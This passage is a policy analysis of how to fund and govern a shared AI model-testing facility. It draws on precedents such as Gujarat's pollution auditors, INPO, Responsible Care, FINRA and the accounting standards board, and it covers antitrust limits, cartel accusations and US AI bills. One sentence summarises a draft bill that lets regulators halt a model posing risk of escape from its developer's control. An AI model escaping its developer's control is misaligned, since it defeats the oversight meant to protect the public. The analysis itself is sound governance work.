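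The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

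An AI testing pool already has a central budget, so it could assign and pay evaluators in the same way. Having a second team repeat the tests would cost more. If each model's tests add $10 million to the facility's costs, repeating the full set for one of the five models it tests each year would cost a tenth of the original $100 million budget. The facility could save money by repeating only selected tests, but the second team would still need the same version of the model and the same access as the first.

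A voluntary pool would also lack the pressure that Gujarat's factories faced. The law required them to have an audit, and the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10 percent of them in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave the pool. Assigning evaluators would therefore help most where developers already had strong reasons to stay.

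Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing a company's assessors after a set period, but a three-year limit on auditors in the old Gujarat system didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants still chose and paid the next auditor. In November 2026, a panel appointed by California's governor recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise.

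### The Health Effects Institute

Companies can also share the cost of research with the agency that regulates them. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, studies how air pollution affects health. For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provided about half of its core funding. One committee of scientists oversees the Institute's research and a separate committee reviews the results. The Institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit its sponsors, and it doesn't recommend regulations.

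In 2000 the Institute published a reanalysis of two influential studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups had challenged the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. Joint funding evidently did not stop the Institute from reaching a conclusion unwelcome to some of the companies that funded it.

Government money would also reduce each developer's leverage. If a government paid half the cost of the five-firm facility, each firm would owe $10 million, and one firm's departure would raise the others' dues by $2.5 million each. To keep that firm, the others would therefore accept a loss of about 6 percent of the tests' value, half as much as before.

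But the government would then be the largest payer. If it left, each firm's dues would double to $20 million, so the firms might accept losing up to a quarter of the tests' value to keep the government in. A regulator and an industry can check each other as long as they want different results. But a government that wanted its own country's developers to win an international race might want reassuring results as much as they did.

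### The cartel charge

Developers outside the founding group have reason to worry that its members will use safety rules against them. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for coordination, Aidan Gomez accused the dominant American developers of trying to form a cartel. Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the charge in its *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a handful of companies both writing the rules for everyone and deciding how fast the technology advances.

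Gomez compared their plans to credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three rating agencies but, he wrote, never published criteria for earning the designation. Issuers paid the agencies to grade their bonds, and 25 years later there were still only three designated agencies. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cited a 1985 European antitrust exemption. Carmakers had argued for it on the grounds that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

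Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, so it has an interest in the outcome. But in the history of credit ratings, the rated companies did pay the evaluators, and newcomers had no clear way in. An AI testing body could have both problems if its founders paid for the tests and decided who qualified.

Others made similar accusations about the antitrust exemption that developers had requested. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called it a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

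Altman told a conference on 15 September that he thought it was good for companies to coordinate so that they had enough time to develop AI safely, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company could work with Anthropic and Google on safety without the limited waiver that Anthropic had proposed.

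Neither answer explains how a smaller company could join or influence the rules. Hassabis comes closer by proposing to open the "Frontier Lab" designation to any organisation whose models meet the benchmarks. But the benchmarks can favour the founders. 李 reports that the Authority would set the criteria for which models need assessment, and that companies left out of the first round could still come under its standards once their models became capable enough. A company could then face rules written before it had a vote. The founders could reduce that risk by publishing the admission criteria and giving later members the same rights as earlier ones.

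### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law treats an agreement to test models very differently from an agreement to slow their development. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic violation. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that coordination on the pace of development would need a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements became part of a lawsuit by four consumers alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company agreed to slow AI development.

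Joint safety work carries less antitrust risk. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, also suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, under which companies can usually share technical information about threats, as distinct from prices, output and business plans.

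Law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cautions that existing antitrust safe harbours, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. Joint research is still subject to antitrust law under the Act, but courts must weigh a venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and ventures that notify the government in advance face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. SEMATECH filed its membership changes under the Act. Standards bodies can get similar protection if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals, but the companies that take part are not covered.

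A testing pool would therefore be safer legally if it reported its findings and let each developer decide when to release its own model. An agreement among members not to release any model until the facility approved it could look like a limit on output. According to Clubic, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge made a similar point about the slowdown proposals, saying the developers could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence of them.

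Members that agreed to make tests easier because a large payer demanded it could be taking a legal risk as well as a safety risk. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warned that developers could face charges if they jointly agreed not to adopt safety measures. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion after the companies worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

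Antitrust law also complicates the advice to exclude firms that don't pay. If customers refuse to buy uncertified models, denying a certificate to a rival that is willing to pay could shut it out of the market. A pool has a better defence if it offers every developer the same published terms and lets rejected applicants appeal to someone independent.

Before they started, the founders could use the Justice Department's business-review process to ask how it viewed their plan. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. In November, people still disagreed about whether existing law was clear enough, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate the question.

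### Dues and votes for small developers

Open admission doesn't help small companies that can't afford the dues. SEMATECH's $1 million minimum kept out several small chip makers, and a $20 million fee would exclude many AI developers. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a company that invested $200 million in AI would owe only $100,000 a year. But if a full set of tests costs the facility $10 million per model, someone else would have to pay nearly all the cost of testing that company's model.

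Many small developers' models would probably not need the full set of tests. Suppose the facility can screen a model for signs of dangerous abilities for $500,000, and ten small companies each want one model screened. If each pays $100,000, the five large members have to cover the other $4 million, or $800,000 each, which adds 4 percent to their dues. In return, the large members get some protection from an accident at a small company and can better answer the charge that they are keeping competitors out.

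With one vote per member, however, the ten small companies could outvote the five large ones while paying about 1 percent of the budget. The large companies probably wouldn't accept this for long. The small companies could instead elect one or two of the four industry directors on the nine-seat board, which would let them influence the rules without controlling the budget.

The pool should also decide in advance who pays for the full tests when a screening finds something dangerous. If the small company had to pay the $10 million itself, it would have good reason to avoid the screening. Paying from the common budget would remove this reason, and the members could limit their expense by setting aside enough each year for one or two such cases.

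## Membership required by law, insurers or regulators

A deposit or an exit fee binds only the firms that agree to it, but outsiders can put pressure on any firm. A law can make membership a condition of a licence or protect members from some lawsuits. An insurer can refuse to cover firms that leave, and customers can insist on a certificate.

The loss doesn't have to be large to keep a firm in the pool. In the linear five-firm game, a firm gains $12 million a year by leaving, so any larger loss is enough. A penalty also makes firms more willing to pay when they doubt that the others will. If the facility needs all five payments, a firm needs to be 84 percent confident that each of the others will pay before it pays too. A $12 million penalty for not paying lowers that to 67 percent. A penalty above $20 million, a full year's dues, makes paying the best choice whatever the others do. It also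 stops free-riding at the $80 million threshold, where a firm gains $20 million by keeping its money.

A penalty keeps a firm from leaving only if the firm thinks the penalty is likely enough. Suppose a licence is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, and the developer sees a 1 percent chance of losing it if it leaves. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, which is less than it saves by leaving. A $13 million fine that it was sure to receive would be a better deterrent.

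Four American bodies differ in how much a firm loses by leaving.

| Body | What a firm loses by leaving | Who enforces it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, a chemical industry safety programme | Its place in the trade association | The association, which had expelled nobody when researchers studied it | Members did not cut pollution faster than other firms |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Probably its property insurance | An insurer, with the federal regulator behind it | No plant owner had left by 2011, and safety improved |
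| FINRA, which regulates brokers | The right to do most securities business | The federal securities regulator | Steady funding, but complaints of leniency |
| Financial Accounting Standards Board | Nothing, because companies owe its levy without joining | Federal law | A levy replaced voluntary contributions |

### A chemical industry programme without sanctions

American chemical makers launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Like public confidence in AI developers, the industry's reputation was a public good that no company could restore alone.

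The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but set no emission levels. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership for persistently ignoring the codes, but it had never done so.

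In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms sent to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of these firms were members in 1990, and 160 were in 1996.

A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each type of chemical business and each year, they then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of size *s*:

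*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*².

A facility's score was the standardised difference between its actual emissions and *E*\*, so a positive score meant the facility was dirtier than similar ones. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself, so that lasting differences between firms could not affect the result. That estimate was also negative but could have been due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership slowed firms' improvement, and better evidence that it did not speed it up.

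The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

Firms that polluted more than others in the same business were also more likely to be members. A dirty firm has more to gain from a respectable label, and outsiders could not easily tell which members deserved it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this problem adverse selection. The results could also have arisen because members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, or because they had already made the easiest cuts. The statistical models explained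 little of the variation in how much firms improved.

An AI testing pool could have the same problem. A law that penalised developers for leaving, but not for sending weak engineers or submitting models late, would keep them in the pool without improving the tests. Members also have to stand to lose something if they participate poorly, so someone has to check their work.

By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King also compared self-regulation programmes more widely in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, and concluded that effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more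 successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

### Nuclear plants that depend on each other

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No law required them to. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that the accident made the utilities notice that federal liability law had turned them into each other's insurers. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), similarly attributes the utilities' support to their recognition that one utility's actions affect all of them.

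Around 2010, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each nuclear site every two years. Many team members were on loan from other utilities. INPO graded each site from one, the best, to five. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a four had to explain the grade on the spot.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that executives could not skip the meeting held by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the publication that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. He said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

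Utilities also had a financial reason to stay. They insured their plants against damage and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they owned together. The insurer saw INPO's grades and charged safer sites less. It required plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried the second option, and the insurer's board would probably have considered cancelling the coverage of one that did.

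The dues were small by comparison. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, almost the same as the hypothetical facility's, and each utility paid according to how many reactors it owned. If dues covered the whole budget, they came to about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in about that much in a day. Leaving would have saved a utility about a day's sales per reactor, too little to justify running its reactors uninsured.

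The NRC could also act on what INPO found. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees had slept on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. In January 1988, INPO (1988) wrote to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board about serious performance problems at the plant and the head office. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

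It is hard to say how much of INPO's success came from peer pressure and how much from the threat of sanctions. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO's early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But according to King and Lenox, when he compared it with Responsible Care, he stressed the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition. Chemical executives met regularly too, and their association considered shaming its best means of pressure, yet its members did not outperform other firms. This suggests that peer pressure alone is not enough, although two industries are too few to be sure.

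AI developers are similar in number to nuclear utilities, but they compete about as hard as chemical companies. Nuclear utilities could share safety lessons without helping rivals take their customers. This would be harder for AI developers, so they would probably need stronger outside pressure than the utilities did.

INPO's secrecy is also a poor fit for a body meant to reassure the public. INPO argued that plant staff would speak less freely if it published its assessments, and won in 1993 after nine years in court with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. A review that the utilities commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities refused. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, makes a broader complaint, quoting an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear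 industry to regulate itself". A government that relies on an industry body to find problems may lose the ability to find them itself.

### Brokers who must join FINRA

A broker that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires brokers and dealers to join a national securities association, such as FINRA, unless they trade only on an exchange to which they belong, according to a fact sheet from the SEC, the federal securities regulator.

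This requirement had a gap for decades. The SEC's notice in the Federal Register (2023) describes an old exemption for exchange members that did a little trading elsewhere on their own account. When the SEC created it, these members were typically small businesses on the floor of a single exchange. The exemption later let some firms trade off their exchanges without FINRA's direct supervision and without reporting their trades in US government bonds to FINRA. The SEC narrowed the exemption in 2023. An AI law that defined "frontier developer" by how companies built models in 2026 could develop a similar gap much sooner.

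Compulsory membership raises a lot of money at little cost to each firm. FINRA (2026) expects $1.623 billion in operating revenue in 2026, including about $110 million from other regulators that pay for its services. Its member firms took in $776.8 billion in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. Even if members paid all of FINRA's operating revenue, they would be paying about 0.2 percent of their own. Most of FINRA's funding comes from three fees, including one based on each firm's revenue and another on its trading, so its income grows with the industry.

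FINRA can also collect more than it needs, since members can't respond by leaving. In March 2026 it announced a $100 million rebate, 17 months after announcing that its fees would rise (The DESK, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*, 2026). In its annual report, FINRA (2026) reported 2025 investment returns of $222.2 million and a gain of 8.8 percent on its reserve, which implies a reserve of roughly $2.5 billion, or about a year and a half of operating revenue. A voluntary testing pool could hardly ask its members for that much.

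Secure funding has not protected FINRA from accusations that it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could use that label to warn investors, though SLCG thought at least 13 brokerages deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle investors' claims, and one year is a short trial, but Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran FINRA's enforcement department.

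These complaints suggest that a member can influence a regulator without threatening to leave. Compulsory dues would make a testing body less vulnerable to pressure from its largest payer, but it would still need independent directors and repeat tests.

### From contributions to a levy

FINRA's members have to join, whereas the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American companies, is funded by companies that don't belong to it.

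Before 2002, the board relied on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, and on sales of its publications. Some of its money therefore came from the businesses that had to follow its rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the contributions with an annual fee on companies whose securities trade publicly. The fee rises with a company's market value, and the SEC reviews it every year.

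A company can't withhold this fee because it dislikes a new rule. It could still lobby against the rule, but the board would not have to consider whether adopting it would put next year's salaries at risk. A levy also suits accounting standards because anyone can follow them, so the board has little to withhold from a company that doesn't pay. Open specifications for AI testing have the same problem, and a levy could fund them too.

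### Laws and bills on AI testing

By early December 2026, several American states had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, summarised the state laws in late November. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, large developers have had to make their safety frameworks public and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law, the RAISE Act, will follow in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

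The Illinois law comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny, but an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without testing what its model can do. A developer could therefore meet such an audit requirement without ever using a secure laboratory.

California passed further AI laws in September 2026, but as of November the state had still not taken over the choice of evaluators.

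Bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend dangerous systems. Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The draft builds on a framework limited to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research budgets above $1 billion.

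Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

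A developer would therefore not lose the right to release its models just by leaving a testing pool. It would still be required to have evaluators, so the pressure to stay would depend on how easily it could find others.

The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement. Developers deciding in 2027 whether to fund a laboratory might not know whether that requirement would still exist when the laboratory opened.

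### Buying an audit instead of funding the pool

None of the measures that Tam and Baker Botts describe would clearly require developers to pay for a common facility. Each developer could hire its own auditor, as the signatories of the White House Accord have already agreed to do.

If the law required testing but accepted either the pool's tests or a registered private auditor's, whether firms stayed in the pool would depend on the price of a private audit. In the linear game, a firm that leaves while the other four stay still gets $32 million in benefits, but it has to buy an audit. If the audit costs $15 million, the firm nets $17 million, less than the $20 million it would get by staying. If the audit costs $8 million, the firm nets $24 million and leaves. If all five firms left, each would spend $8 million to satisfy the law, and the shared facility would close.

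Strict standards for auditors can therefore protect the pool as well as the public. If the law requires laboratory tests by qualified specialists, a separate audit will probably cost more than $12 million, which gives firms a reason to share. They may have no such reason if the law accepts a review of documents. A firm that already has an acceptable auditor under the Accord would spend nothing extra by leaving, so the legal duty wouldn't keep it in the pool.

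A legislature could prevent firms from opting out of funding a shared facility by charging every covered developer a levy, even those that hired their own auditors. Firms could still compete for good auditors, and the facility could check the auditors' work.

### Monopoly, entry and foreign developers

Compulsory membership also prevents firms from protesting bad management by leaving. If bad management reduced the value of the shared tests from $40 million to $15 million a year for each firm, members of a voluntary pool would leave or demand changes. Members that needed the pool's certificate to operate would keep paying $20 million. A rival testing body would give them an alternative, but the two might compete by being lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. A better safeguard would be a government agency with enough staff to repeat some of the tests and the power to replace the pool's managers.

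Compulsory dues could keep smaller companies out of the market, depending on how the dues are calculated. If companies owed a flat $20 million once their AI revenue reached $500 million, a company just at that threshold would pay 4 percent of that revenue. At FINRA's rate of roughly 0.2 percent, it would pay about $1 million. Proportional dues would also give companies less reason to stay just below the threshold.

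National laws can't reach every developer. If four of the five firms had to pay and the fifth were beyond the law's reach, each of the four would net $12 million and the fifth would get $32 million. The four would still be better off than with no facility, but each would gain another $12 million by moving beyond the law's reach too, if moving were free. But if the United States made tests a condition of selling there, a foreign developer would have to pay or lose its American customers, who would probably be worth far more than $12 million a year.

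Kahn points out that other countries might come to rely on a strict American body, as many drug regulators already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration. But he notes that access to the American market gives no leverage over a government that builds a dangerous model for its own military.

### A clear path from voluntary to mandatory

Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary tests and make them compulsory once they had proved effective. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting this way. But he said in Kahn's article that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and he wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

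Some developers would have reason to support mandatory membership. When three firms pay in the linear game, each nets $4 million, while the two free-riders net $24 million each. If a law made all five pay, each would net $20 million. The three payers would gain $16 million each, and the other two would lose only $4 million each. Founders of a voluntary body may therefore ask for a law to spread the cost, even if they also hope it will burden smaller rivals.

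A law requiring membership also needs an agency to administer it. Kahn reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, which helps explain why the Trump administration considered placing an AI body under the SEC in July 2026. The accounting board is a more encouraging precedent in one respect, because Congress gave secure funding to a private body that already had staff and working methods.

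The prospect of a law could still weaken the voluntary pool, since a developer that expects everyone to pay in two years may see no reason to pay now. Congress could counter this by crediting early dues against the later levy and charging more to firms that waited. SEMATECH similarly charged late joiners for the years they had missed.

In the linear game, each $20 million payment leaves a firm $12 million worse off. If the firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a credit next year for the full $20 million is worth $18 million, which more than covers the loss. But the firm gets the credit only if the law passes, so it should pay early only if it thinks the law has at least a two-in-three chance of passing, because two-thirds of $18 million is $12 million. A vague promise of future regulation would probably not persuade the firm, but it could be persuaded by a law that had already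 passed, with a fixed starting date and a named agency to decide whether the tests worked.
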